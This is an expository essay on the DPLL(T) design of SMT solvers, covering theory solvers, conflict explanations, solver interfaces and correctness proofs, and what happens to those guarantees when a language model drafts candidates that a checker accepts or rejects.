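# DPLL(T) as a template for checkers that explain rejections to a language model

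## How a DPLL(T) solver divides the work between search and checking

DPLL(T) is the standard design for programs that solve Satisfiability Modulo Theories (SMT) problems, which combine logical choices ("either the task starts early or the delivery is late") with facts from a specialised domain, usually some form of arithmetic. The initials come from Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the underlying search procedure around 1960, and the T stands for "theory", the logician's name for the specialised domain. A DPLL(T) solver consists of two cooperating programs. One searches through combinations of choices without access to their meaning. The other checks whether the facts in a given combination can all hold in the domain and, if they can't, returns a small group of them that cannot all be true together. The search then avoids every combination that contains that group.

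SMT solvers are mostly used inside other software. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, lists theorem provers, static checkers for program code, compilers and generators of unit tests among the tools that contain one. A DPLL(T) solver divides the work between search and checking, and a similar division appears wherever a language model drafts a plan, an action or a program and conventional software, such as a compiler or a plan validator, accepts or rejects the draft. A language model does not search systematically, however, and how much of the solver's design still works when a model replaces the search is an open question. In both settings, the generator is whatever proposes candidates, either the Boolean search in a solver or the language model. The checker is the external program that accepts or rejects a candidate by fixed rules. In DPLL(T), the checker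 is called the theory solver.

### Literals, clauses and theories

SMT builds on a simpler problem, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which is to find truth values for the statements in a formula that make the whole formula true, or to establish that none exist. A literal is an atomic statement, such as "task B starts at least 3 hours after task A", or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨, and is true when at least one of them is true. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, all of which must be true, and assigns truth values in two ways. When all but one of a clause's literals are already false, the remaining one must be true, so the solver adds it to the assignment; this is called unit propagation. When no clause forces a value, the solver picks an unassigned literal, gives it a truth value and marks it as a decision so that it can revise the choice later. *Solving SAT and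 SAT Modulo Theories*, by Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, reports that by the mid-2000s such solvers could handle industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

A small scheduling problem shows where they fall short. A workshop has to fix starting times, in whole hours, for tasks A, B and C, and for two further tasks, F and G, that have nothing to do with them. Four literals concern the times:

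- p: B − A ≥ 3 (B starts at least 3 hours after A)
- q: C − B ≥ 4 (C starts at least 4 hours after B)
- r: C − A ≤ 5 (C starts at most 5 hours after A)
- d: G − F ≥ 2 (G starts at least 2 hours after F)

Two more literals are plain yes-or-no statements. The literal e means that the customer accepts a late delivery, and m means that tasks F and G run on separate machines. The workshop's requirements are four clauses: p, q, r ∨ e, and d ∨ m.

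A SAT solver can make p, q and r true together because it treats them as unrelated variables. Arithmetically, they can't all be true. If B comes at least 3 hours after A and C at least 4 hours after B, then C comes at least 7 hours after A, but under r it can come at most 5 hours after A. This conflict isn't in the four clauses but follows from the theory, which fixes the meaning of symbols such as − and ≤.

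One remedy, called the eager approach, is to write the missing facts into the formula before the search begins. It works with any off-the-shelf SAT solver, but each theory needs its own translation, and the translation can become very large. Barrett and colleagues give a worst case that is exponential for constraints on differences, like those above, and doubly exponential for linear arithmetic in general. General-purpose theorem provers are not an easy alternative either. Sebastiani (2007), in *Lazy Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, notes that even "if x ≤ y then x ≤ y + 1024" can be difficult for such a prover, since it would need axioms for "+", "≤" and the number 1024.

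Many theories have fast specialised procedures, but these accept only conjunctions, which are lists of literals that must all hold at once, with no "or". Expanding a formula into every conjunction that would satisfy it usually produces too many to check one at a time. The lazy approach, on which DPLL(T) builds, uses a SAT solver to handle the "or" and a theory solver to handle the arithmetic, and adds facts of arithmetic only when a candidate assignment violates them. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found this approach several orders of magnitude faster than eager translation in many cases.

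### The loop on the scheduling example

In its plainest form the loop runs as follows.

1. The solver replaces each atomic statement with a Boolean variable and keeps a table for translating back. The inequalities disappear from view, and only the letters p, q, r, d, e and m remain.
2. The Boolean search, or engine, looks for an assignment that satisfies the clauses. The one-literal clauses force p and q. The engine then decides, in this order, that r is true, d is true, e is false and m is false. All four clauses hold.
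3. The solver translates the assignment back and sends the theory solver the conjunction of the arithmetic literals: B − A ≥ 3, C − B ≥ 4, C − A ≤ 5 and G − F ≥ 2.
4. The theory solver finds the conjunction inconsistent, because 3 + 4 exceeds 5, and returns an explanation: a subset of the literals that is already infeasible by itself. Here the explanation is {p, q, r}. It omits d, which plays no part in the clash.
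5. The engine negates the explanation and adds the result to its list as a learned clause: ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r, where ¬ means "not". In words, at least one of the three has to be false.
6. The engine backjumps. Since p and q are fixed, the learned clause leaves only one possibility, that r is false. The engine therefore undoes its decisions on r, d, e and m in a single step, returns to the point where only p and q held, and records ¬r there.
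7. The search resumes. With r false, the clause r ∨ e forces e. The engine decides again that d is true and m false, and the theory solver accepts, for instance with A at hour 0, B at 3, C at 7, F at 0 and G at 2. The customer gets a late delivery.

If the workshop had added the clause ¬e, meaning that the customer refuses to wait, the learned clause would have led to a contradiction with no decision left to undo, and the engine would have reported that no schedule exists. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues prove that, under conditions they state, both this report and the acceptance in step 7 are trustworthy.

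The explanation in step 4 is a minimal core, which means that removing any one member leaves a feasible set. Without r, A, B and C can take the times 0, 3 and 7; without q, 0, 3 and 5; and without p, 0, 0 and 4. Minimality matters because a clause learned from a smaller core excludes more assignments. If the theory solver had rejected the candidate without an explanation, the engine could still have learned the negation of the whole assignment, ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬d ∨ e ∨ m. That clause is correct but of little use, because it blocks only the assignment that has just failed. Six assignments satisfy the original clauses with r true, and they differ only in d, e and m. Without explanations, the engine might propose all six before it tried r false, whereas the explanation {p, q, r} rules them all out after one rejection.

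A clause over only the conflicting literals eliminates more assignments than a clause over the whole assignment, and the gap widens fast as problems grow. *DPLL(T)*, a University of Washington course text, gives an example with 100 variables, three of which cause the conflict. A clause over all 100 literals eliminates one assignment, while a clause over those three eliminates 2^97. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues note that in real problems the negation of a whole assignment may contain thousands of literals. A minimal core need not be unique or the smallest available. For example, any two of x ≥ 5, x ≤ 3 and x = 4 conflict, so the three statements contain three different cores, and which one the engine receives depends on the order in which the theory solver tests them. Finding the smallest core is computationally hard in general, so practical solvers use a near-minimal one.

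Backjumping uses the same information. The 1962 procedure revised only the latest decision. In the example, it would have changed m from false to true, left r unchanged, and run into the same conflict between A, B and C. Backjumping goes back as far as the conflict permits, though not always to the beginning, as a purely Boolean example from Nieuwenhuis and colleagues shows. An engine decides on statement 1, which forces 2; then on 3, which forces 4; then on 5, which forces the negation of 6. A clause that mentions only 2, 5 and 6 then fails. The engine traces the forced literals back to their causes and derives a new clause, "not 2 or not 5". It returns to the point just after it set 1 and 2, dropping the decision on 3 because 3 had nothing to do with the failure. There it adds "not 5", which it keeps whatever value it later gives 3.

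In the version of the loop given above, the theory solver checks only complete assignments. This offline arrangement lets the designer use the SAT solver without modifying it and restart it after every rejection. It also wastes work, because if the first two of a hundred decisions contradict each other, the SAT solver still makes the other 98 before the theory solver checks any of them. Online solvers therefore check partial assignments during the search, and repair the current assignment after a conflict instead of starting over. This requires extra calls to the theory solver, many of which find nothing wrong, and solvers differ in how often they check. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues still regard the combination of partial checks and repair in place as crucial for efficiency, and found it in nearly every competitive SMT solver of their time.

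### What a theory solver has to provide

In the account of Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, the engine and the theory solver both hold the current assignment. Only the engine has the clauses, and it treats every literal as a bare symbol whose meaning is available only to the theory solver. Because the two programs share so little information, the same engine can handle linear arithmetic, arrays or strings once a designer plugs in a different theory solver. A short list of operations is also enough to describe how they interact.

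In incremental assertion, the engine notifies the theory solver of each literal that becomes true, and the theory solver updates its internal state. Processing one more literal should take less time than processing the whole list again, or else frequent checks take more time than they save.

On request, the theory solver runs a *consistency check* to decide whether the literals asserted so far can all hold together. For difference constraints, each literal has the form x ≤ y + k and becomes an arrow from x to y with weight k. Thus p, rewritten as A ≤ B − 3, is an arrow from A to B with weight −3; q is an arrow from B to C with weight −4; and r, which says C ≤ A + 5, is an arrow from C to A with weight 5. A set of such constraints is feasible exactly when no closed loop of arrows has a negative total. The loop A, B, C, A totals −3 − 4 + 5 = −2, so p, q and r cannot all hold. For harder theories,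 the engine may request a quick, incomplete check most of the time and save the full check for assignments it is otherwise ready to accept. A theory solver that accepts should also be able to produce a model, which gives concrete values such as the starting times in step 7.

When the engine backtracks, it undoes decisions, and the theory solver has to withdraw the corresponding literals, preferably without recomputing what remains. In the graph, this means deleting the most recent arrows from a stack.

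After a failed check, the theory solver must return an explanation, which is an inconsistent subset of the asserted literals. The check often produces this subset as a by-product. In the example, the negative loop consists of the arrows for p, q and r, so those three literals form the explanation, and d is left out because its arrow lies elsewhere in the graph. The same idea works in more advanced mathematics. Isabel, Rodríguez-Carbonell and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields*, built a theory solver for polynomial equations of the kind that occur in cryptographic proofs. One of its modules passes the equations f₁ = 0, …, fₖ = 0 to an ordinary computer algebra program. If that program can write the number 1 as a sum g₁f₁ + … + gₖfₖ, the equations have no common solution, since at a solution the sum would equal 0. The explanation consists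 of the equations whose multiplier gᵢ is not zero. Anyone who distrusts the algebra program can check its answer by multiplying out the sum. The module is incomplete. When it finds no such sum, it has not shown that a solution exists, so it returns "unknown".

These operations are enough for a working solver. Two other, optional operations let the theory solver contribute before a conflict occurs.

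*Theory propagation* reports literals that already follow from the current assignment. Once p and q hold, C starts at least 7 hours after A, so r must be false. A theory solver with propagation returns ¬r immediately, so the engine never decides on r and the conflict in step 4 does not occur. If the engine later needs to trace a conflict back through ¬r, it requests a justification, and the theory solver returns p and q. Written as a clause, this is ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r, which the engine would otherwise have learned from the conflict in step 4. The justification may use only literals that preceded the propagation, because later ones could make the chain of reasons circular. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues therefore number the arrows in the graph as they arrive and search only the older ones.

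Whether a solver should propagate every consequence depends on how much computation it takes to find them all. For difference constraints, the same researchers measured speedups of several orders of magnitude from reporting every consequence immediately. For the theory of equality, where the solver reasons about statements such as "if a = b then f(a) = f(b)", they found that detecting every implied inequality took too much computation, and reporting only some of them worked better.

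*Requests for case splits* handle theories whose own reasoning contains an "or". Suppose that B and C must not start at the same hour. No single arrow expresses B ≠ C, because either B comes earlier or C does. A theory solver could explore both cases internally, but it would then need its own machinery for making and undoing choices, which the engine already has. *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*, by Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, proposes that the engine make the choice instead. The theory solver sends the engine a clause that is true in the theory, here "B = C or B < C or C < B", and the engine branches on it as it would on any other clause. In the paper's array example, if writing a value v at position i leaves the entry at position j unchanged, then either i and j differ or the entry at i was already v, and the engine can try each possibility in turn.

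Such a clause may contain statements that appear nowhere in the original problem, like B < C above, and this is what is new about the scheme. A theory solver that kept adding new statements could keep the search going forever, so they must all come from a finite set determined by the input. The scheme makes the theory solver much simpler to write, because it has to detect an inconsistency only after the engine has decided every case the solver sent it.

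### How current solvers open the engine to outside code

For a long time, each SMT solver connected its SAT engine and theory solver through private code, so replacing the SAT engine meant rewriting the connection. A standard interface called IPASIR let other programs interact with a SAT solver, but only between runs. In *IPASIR-UP* (2023), Fazekas, Niemetz and colleagues proposed an extension that lets outside code interact with the solver during a search. They refined it in *Satisfiability Modulo User Propagators* (2024) after discussions with solver developers. UP stands for user propagator, the outside code that acts as the theory solver. The researchers added the interface to the SAT solver CaDiCaL in about 800 lines of C++ and used the result as the SAT engine of the SMT solver cvc5.

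*User-Propagation for Custom Theories in SMT Solving* (Bjørner, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2022) describes a comparable interface in the SMT solver Z3. Both interfaces work through callbacks, which are functions that the user writes and the engine calls when a certain event occurs. Their operations correspond almost one for one to those in the previous section.

| Operation | IPASIR-UP | Z3 user propagator |
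|---|---|---|
| Report that a literal or value is now fixed | `notify_assignment` | `Fixed`; also `Eq` and `Diseq` |
| Report a new decision | `notify_new_decision_level` | `Push` |
| Report that the engine has undone decisions | `notify_backtrack` | `Pop` |
| Check a complete assignment | `cb_check_found_model` | `Final` |
| Return a conflict or other clause | `cb_has_external_clause`, `cb_add_external_clause_lit` | possible from within most callbacks |
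| Return an implied literal | `cb_propagate` | possible from within most callbacks |
| Justify an implied literal afterwards | `cb_add_reason_clause_lit` | no separate callback |
| Choose the next decision | `cb_decide` | `Decide` |

The solver clingo, from the neighbouring field of answer set programming, has a shorter version of the same contract. Its documentation, Potassco's *Clingo::Propagator*, lists four callbacks: one each for setting up, propagating consequences, undoing and checking.

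Some details of IPASIR-UP reflect practical experience with explanations. Outside code may return an implied literal without a reason, and the engine requests the reason only if that literal matters in a later conflict, so outside code need not justify literals that never do. The user can also mark a clause as forgettable. Engines periodically delete learned clauses because a long list slows the search, and only the author of the outside code can judge whether storing a clause takes less work than deriving it again. The feature in the last row of the table goes beyond the classical theory solver by letting outside code steer the search as well as check it. Fazekas and colleagues warn that overriding the engine's choices carries a high risk of ruining its performance, though they see uses for it in special cases.

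Bjørner and colleagues demonstrate the Z3 interface on the n-queens puzzle, which involves placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. The engine starts without the rules about attacks. Each time it fixes a queen's position, a short callback compares that queen with the ones already placed. If two share a column or a diagonal, the callback reports a conflict that lists only those two queens. The rules can be ordinary program code, with no arithmetic theory behind them, as long as the code can identify which parts of the candidate conflict.

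The measurements mostly support this arrangement. For listing all solutions with a binary number encoding, supplying the rules on demand was faster than stating them all in advance. With a purely Boolean encoding it was not, and the fastest variant stated every rule in advance and used the callbacks only to choose where to place the next queen. For finding a single solution, supplying the rules on demand was much faster with the Boolean encoding too. It also used less memory, needing about 19 megabytes on a 60 by 60 board, compared with 84 and 128 for the two encodings with all rules stated in advance.

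### Where the design came from

Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a proof procedure in 1960, and Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland turned its propositional part into a backtracking search in 1962. For more than three decades, that search revised one decision at a time. In 1996, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah's SAT solver GRASP introduced clause learning, which made backjumping standard. Researchers now call the improved search conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and recent papers often write CDCL(T) where older ones write DPLL(T).

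Theory solvers have a separate history. Greg Nelson, Derek Oppen, Robert Shostak and others developed procedures for conjunctions of facts in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers in several places began combining such procedures with DPLL search in the late 1990s. Sebastiani traces the combination of a DPLL search with a specialised procedure to work on modal and description logics from 1996 onwards, from which SMT researchers adopted it. He also records that researchers used theory conflicts for backjumping in description logics in 1998, resource planning in 1999 and formal verification in 2002, without citations between the communities. This repeated reinvention suggests that the idea comes naturally to anyone connecting a search to a checker that can explain its rejections.

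Around 2000 these efforts produced several lazy solvers, each of which connected the SAT solver and the theory solver in its own way. In 2004 Harald Ganzinger and colleagues presented DPLL(T) as a general engine with an exchangeable theory solver. An implementation called Barcelogic won all four divisions it entered at the 2005 SMT competition, and a 2006 journal article by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues gave the abstract rules and the proofs. The requirements for a theory solver have hardly changed since. Isabel and colleagues listed them in one paragraph when they introduced their solver for polynomial equations in 2026. A theory solver must accept new literals, check consistency, backtrack and explain every conflict, and it may also propagate.

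## What the proofs guarantee and which of their conditions a language model breaks

When a DPLL(T) solver stops, it either returns an assignment that satisfies every clause and is consistent with the theory, or reports that no such assignment exists. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every run ends and both answers are correct. Their proofs describe the search by a handful of rules, without data structures or heuristics, which makes it easy to see what the guarantees depend on. Most of the conditions concern the generator, and a language model does not meet them. If a model replaces the Boolean search, whatever the checker accepts is still correct by the checker's rules, but the loop may miss a solution that exists, so failing to find one no longer proves that there is none.

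### The search as a set of rules

The state of the search consists of F, the current list of clauses, and M, the list of literals that the engine has made true so far, in order, with a mark on each decision. The search starts with an empty M and moves from state to state by six rules.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | some literal has no value yet | adds the literal to M and marks it as a decision |
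| UnitPropagate | all but one of a clause's literals are false, and the last has no value | adds the last literal to M |
| Backjump | a clause is false under M, and M contains a decision | cuts M back to an earlier point and adds a literal that already followed there |
| Fail | a clause is false under M, and M contains no decision | ends the run with the answer "unsatisfiable" |
| Learn | a clause follows from F and uses only atoms already present | adds the clause to F |
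| Forget | a clause in F follows from the other clauses | removes the clause from F |

The Boolean example from the account of backjumping has six atoms and four clauses: ¬1 ∨ 2, ¬3 ∨ 4, ¬5 ∨ ¬6 and 6 ∨ ¬5 ∨ ¬2. A superscript d marks decisions. M is 1ᵈ 2 3ᵈ 4 5ᵈ ¬6 when the fourth clause becomes false. Backjump requires a clause that follows from F and would have forced a literal earlier. Here that clause is ¬2 ∨ ¬5, and M becomes 1ᵈ 2 ¬5. The older procedure, which only reverses the latest decision, would have produced 1ᵈ 2 3ᵈ 4 ¬5.

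### Why the search ends and why its answer is right

Lemma 2.7 of the paper shows that every literal in M, apart from the decisions, follows logically from the original clauses and the decisions that precede it. Decide is therefore the only rule that can add a literal that doesn't follow from them. The answer will be correct however the decisions are made, even at random, although a bad heuristic may take far longer. The lemma also shows that learning and forgetting never change which assignments satisfy F.

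An answer of "unsatisfiable" is correct because Fail applies only when a clause is false and M contains no decisions. Everything in M then follows from the original clauses alone, so those clauses contradict one another. A further lemma shows that whenever a clause is false, either Fail or Backjump applies, so the engine never gets stuck in a conflict.

The termination proof for Theorem 2.10 measures progress by counting the forced literals at each level of M. Level 0 holds the literals before the first decision, level 1 those that follow from the first decision, and so on. For each level, the proof subtracts the number of forced literals from n, the number of atoms. It then compares two states level by level, starting from level 0. At the first level where the numbers differ, the state with the smaller number is further advanced. The number of satisfied clauses and the length of M don't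 work as measures of progress because both can fall after a backjump.

In the example, n is 6. Just before the conflict, level 0 contains no forced literals, and levels 1, 2 and 3 contain the forced literals 2, 4 and ¬6 respectively, which gives the sequence 6, 5, 5, 5. After the backjump, level 1 contains both 2 and ¬5, and the sequence is 6, 4. Reversing only the last decision would have given 6, 5, 4. Both improve on 6, 5, 5, 5, but the backjump improves on it more, even though it discards the literals 3 and 4. A decision makes M longer without changing the existing levels, which the proof also counts as progress. Since n is finite and every application of the first four rules moves the state forward in this order, the search can't go on forever.

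This proof does not require learning, because a solver with only Decide, UnitPropagate, Backjump and Fail already terminates with the right answer. If the solver also learns and forgets clauses, the proof only has to exclude runs that eventually do nothing but learn and forget. Learning affects the length of the search. For some families of unsatisfiable formulas, a solver without learning needs a proof exponentially longer than the shortest one. A solver that learns clauses and restarts from time to time can match the shortest proofs possible with resolution, the standard rule for combining two clauses.

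The extension to theories replaces "follows from F" with "follows from F in the theory" and adds a rule for theory propagation. When the theory solver finds M inconsistent, the negation of its explanation is a clause that is false under M, so Backjump or Fail applies as before. The results hold for every theory that has a procedure for deciding whether a conjunction of literals is consistent.

In the theory version, whether the solver must keep earlier explanations depends on how it reacts to a rejection. A solver that repairs M in place can discard each explanation immediately after backjumping and still be complete, because the repaired M records what the search has ruled out. A solver that restarts from an empty M has no such record, so the proof for the simplest design, which restarts after every rejected assignment, relies on keeping the learned clauses permanently. A repair loop in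 which a language model writes a complete new draft after each rejection is closer to the restarting solver, so it depends on keeping earlier explanations.

### How much an explanation excludes

In a problem with 20 atoms, a three-literal explanation excludes one-eighth of the possible assignments, 2^17 = 131,072 of 2^20 = 1,048,576. A checker that only returns "no" would have to reject those assignments one at a time.

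Explanations rule out some of the same assignments, so their effects don't add up. Six explanations over six separate groups of three atoms still leave (7/8)^6 of the assignments, about 45 percent. A solver eliminates more assignments than the explanations alone because it also draws conclusions from each new clause. In the scheduling problem, the learned clause forced r to be false, which halved the remaining assignments.

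When a language model generates the candidates, an explanation's value depends less on how many assignments it excludes than on how often the model would have proposed them. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in nine drafts out of ten. An explanation that stops this mistake and otherwise leaves the model's choices unchanged makes each draft ten times as likely to succeed, even if it excludes few assignments. If the model was unlikely to repeat the mistake, the explanation helps very little. Any gain also depends on the model acting on the explanation, which a solver would do automatically.

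### The conditions that fail

The termination proof relies on counting literals, so it needs a fixed, finite set of atoms. A language model can introduce new atoms in every draft. Asked to repair the workshop's schedule, it might split task B in two or rent another machine, which a solver limited to the original six atoms could not do. Sometimes such a change is the best repair. But the explanation {p, q, r} doesn't cover the two new halves of B, so the same clash can recur under new names, and the model can keep introducing names without limit. A designer can restore a finite set by restricting the output to listed actions and a maximum length, but this rules out repairs that introduce new atoms.

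Learned clauses also have to be binding. Once ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r is in the list, UnitPropagate applies it at every later step. In a repair loop, the corresponding sentence is part of the prompt and only changes how likely each continuation is. Even a model's own record of its attempts may not stop it from repeating them. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) examined the written reasoning of models from early 2025 on eight computational tasks, including the 24 game, where a player combines four given numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another repeated the same few attempts about 90 times and used up its budget. Newer models may repeat attempts less often, but the proof requires that they never do.

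Third, the loop loses the measure of progress. A model that repairs one fault may introduce another or bring back one it removed two drafts earlier, so the number of errors the checker reports can fall from five to one and then rise to four. Unless some quantity improves with every draft, the loop can cycle, and a falling error count doesn't show that a solution is near.

Backjump leaves everything before its return point unchanged, but it can discard later decisions that had no part in the conflict. In the scheduling example, the engine dropped its decision on d, which was unrelated to the clash, and had to make it again. A language model could improve on this by changing only the time of task C, but it could also rewrite the whole schedule, including parts the checker hadn't objected to. The solver's behaviour is cruder but predictable, and the ordering in Theorem 2.10 depends on the earlier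 levels staying in place.

Finally, a solver reports infeasibility only after it has derived a contradiction from the original clauses, which can take a lot of work. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) uses SAT solvers to settle whether the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Such a division exists for n = 7824, and a computer can check it in a second. Showing that none exists for n = 7825 took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which the researchers compressed to a 68-gigabyte certificate. A language model that stops after 50 rejected drafts has shown only that those 50 drafts were wrong. If it adds that the task is impossible, that claim also needs to be checked.

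Acceptance does not depend on any of these conditions, because the checker inspects the finished candidate in the same way whether a systematic search, a language model or a guess produced it.

### Resampling and imperfect memory in numbers

In a simple model, probabilities replace the guarantees. Suppose the generator draws each candidate independently, and each is correct with probability p. The average number of tries is then 1/p, and the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1, the loop takes ten tries on average and fails 44 times in a row less than 1 percent of the time, so someone who knew p could take 44 failures as strong evidence that something was wrong. But p is usually unknown. The chance of 44 failures in a row is 64 percent if p is 0.01, and 100 percent if p is 0. Resampling therefore can't establish that a problem is infeasible, however long it continues.

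The same kind of calculation applies to remembered explanations. Suppose that 20 of them have accumulated in the prompt and that the next draft obeys each one independently with probability 0.95. The draft obeys all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so nearly two drafts out of three repeat some known mistake. With 100 explanations, the probability drops to about 0.006. To obey all 20 in 95 percent of drafts, the model would have to obey each one with probability 0.9974. Real failures aren't independent, because a model may avoid or repeat several conflicts together depending on whether it understands their common cause. The calculation only shows why a small rate of disobedience, harmless with one constraint, becomes serious as constraints accumulate. Some designs also store the explanations in a program outside the model, which discards any draft that violates one.

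*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to a loop that produces verified code in four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a program loop) and running a final check with an SMT solver. If every attempt passes the current stage with probability δ, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ = 0.5. The process reaches a verified program with probability 1 whenever δ is greater than zero.

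The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of what is in doubt. Assuming a constant positive δ means assuming that a solution exists and that the model never gets permanently stuck. The theorem also assumes that a failure never sends the work back to an earlier stage, but a new invariant may well require new code. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the average number of attempts would rise from 8 to 30 at δ = 0.5, and from 13 to about 175 at δ = 0.3. Dantas and colleagues support the bound with more than 90,000 trials, but these simulate the same random process, so they confirm the calculation without measuring a language model. The researchers expect δ to drift in practice and propose that engineers monitor it and reset the model's context when it falls below about 0.3.

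A model that searches step by step instead of resampling may overlook some branches. Lu and colleagues consider a tree of yes-or-no decisions with depth d and m solutions among its endpoints. If the searcher keeps the relevant branch open at each decision with probability q, it finds at least one solution with probability 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m. For q = 0.95 and five solutions, that probability is 99.9 percent at depth 6, 89 percent at depth 21 and 21 percent at depth 61, so the searcher would look almost perfect in a test that used only shallow problems.

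These formulas omit the advantage that language models often begin near a solution. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025) reports that what models have learned lets them solve simpler problems with little searching, but that their reasoning can become incomplete when a problem requires them to backtrack. Models can also learn to revise a choice without instruction. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in words. On multiple-choice questions, it abandoned a tentative answer in 32 percent of cases, mostly in favour of the correct one, and its accuracy in those cases was 34 percent higher than in the rest. Such revision raises p but doesn't ensure that the model will consider every option, and planning and programming problems don't come with a short list of options.

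### Incomplete search that still works

A search without the DPLL guarantees can still be useful. In SAT solving, for example, stochastic local search starts from a random complete assignment and changes it piece by piece. Ganesh, Seshia and Jha (2023) note in *Machine learning and logic* that such methods are effective in some settings, especially on randomly generated formulas that have a solution.

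The algorithm that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 is a very simple repair loop. *A Full Derandomization of Schöning's k-SAT Algorithm* (2010) summarises how it picks a clause that the current assignment violates, chooses one of the clause's literals at random and flips that literal's variable. After 3n steps without success, where n is the number of variables, the algorithm starts again from a new random assignment. The violated clause serves as an explanation because at least one of its few variables must change. The algorithm uses this explanation for a single step and then discards it.

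The analysis for clauses of three literals uses r, the number of variables on which the current assignment differs from a fixed solution. The solution satisfies the violated clause, so at least one of the clause's three variables has the wrong value, and flipping one of the three at random reduces r with probability at least 1/3. Even if all the other flips increase r, a walk that starts at distance r reaches zero with probability (1/2)^r, the bound that *Using CSP To Improve Deterministic 3-SAT* (2010) attributes to Schöning. Averaged over random starting points, this becomes (3/4)^n for n variables, so about (4/3)^n restarts are enough, ignoring polynomial factors. For 20 variables, that is roughly 315 restarts of at most 60 flips each, compared with 1,048,576 possible assignments.

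Local search, like a language model, may undo earlier repairs. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) notes that a flip can violate clauses that were satisfied before. It also describes an earlier version of the algorithm, by Christos Papadimitriou, which prints "UNDETERMINED" when it runs out of steps. Schöning's version can give a slightly more informative result, because each restart has a known minimum chance of finding a solution if one exists. With 20 variables, and again ignoring the polynomial factor, the chance that about 1,450 restarts would all miss an existing solution is less than 1 percent. Nobody has a comparable minimum for a language model on an arbitrary task, so the same number of failures by a model doesn't support the same conclusion.

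A generator can gain a lot by changing only the part of a candidate that violates a constraint. The procedure in *A constructive proof of the general Lovasz Local Lemma* (Moser and Tardos, 2009) draws all variables at random and then, as long as some constraint is violated, redraws only the variables in that constraint. Suppose there are m constraints, a random draw violates each with probability at most P, and each shares variables with at most d others. If e × P × (d + 1) is at most 1, where e is about 2.718, a solution always exists, and *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives an average of at most m/d redraws. For 1,000 clauses of ten literals each, where each clause overlaps with at most ten others, that is at most 100 redraws on average. The procedure doesn't record past conflicts or search in a systematic order. It works because loose constraints that seldom overlap leave many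 solutions, and because each redraw changes few variables. Tightly coupled schedules and programs generally don't satisfy the condition.

### A transformer that simulates DPLL

Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can carry out a complete DPLL search, so the broken conditions do not reflect a basic limit of the architecture. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) proves this by specifying a transformer's weights by hand. For any chosen number of variables and clauses, the construction yields a transformer that reads a formula with up to three literals per clause and writes out a DPLL search token by token. The output contains assumptions, forced literals and a special token for backtracking, and it ends in SAT or UNSAT. At each step the network compares the current assignment with all clauses in parallel.

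The network needs only seven layers, but it can write very long text. For a formula with p variables, the proven limit is p × 2^(p+1) steps, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the random formulas that Pan and colleagues tested, the length never exceeded 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. They turned the construction into a working network, and it answered correctly on all 51 test sets, each with 2,000 formulas of 4 to 20 variables.

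A network that learns from examples doesn't automatically acquire the same procedure. The researchers trained ordinary transformers with 70 and 160 million parameters on half a million search transcripts per training set. On formulas of the sizes seen in training, the models classified more than 99 percent correctly. Depending on the kind of formula, 86 to 99 percent of their written searches followed the DPLL rules from start to finish. Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than in training. Even the hand-built network works only on formulas up to the size it was designed for. Its UNSAT answers can be trusted because of the proof about its weights, and no such proof exists for the weights of a trained model. The construction therefore shows that transformers can search systematically, but it gives no assurance about any particular trained model.

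### Convergence proofs with other conditions

Like DPLL(T), counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a setting with proofs about a generator and a checker. A learner proposes a program that fits all the examples collected so far. A verifier either accepts the program or returns a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and the learner then proposes another program. Unlike an explanation, a counterexample need not identify the part of the program that caused the failure.

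*Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) gives conditions under which such a loop converges. The learner must be consistent, meaning that it proposes a candidate that fits everything it has received whenever one exists. The checker, which the paper calls the teacher, must return information that rules out the current candidate and never rules out a correct one. If both conditions hold and a correct candidate exists, the loop converges to a correct candidate in the limit, but this may take infinitely many rounds. The loop finishes in finitely many rounds if the set of candidates is finite, or if the learner always picks the simplest consistent candidate under an ordering in which only finitely many candidates are simpler than any given one. A further method uses carefully chosen initial queries to make an infinite space manageable.

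A sound compiler or plan validator can often meet the teacher's conditions. A language model falls short on consistency, because that requires obeying every past message. It also doesn't try candidates in order of simplicity. It tends to propose candidates that resemble its training data, and it may almost never write a correct program.

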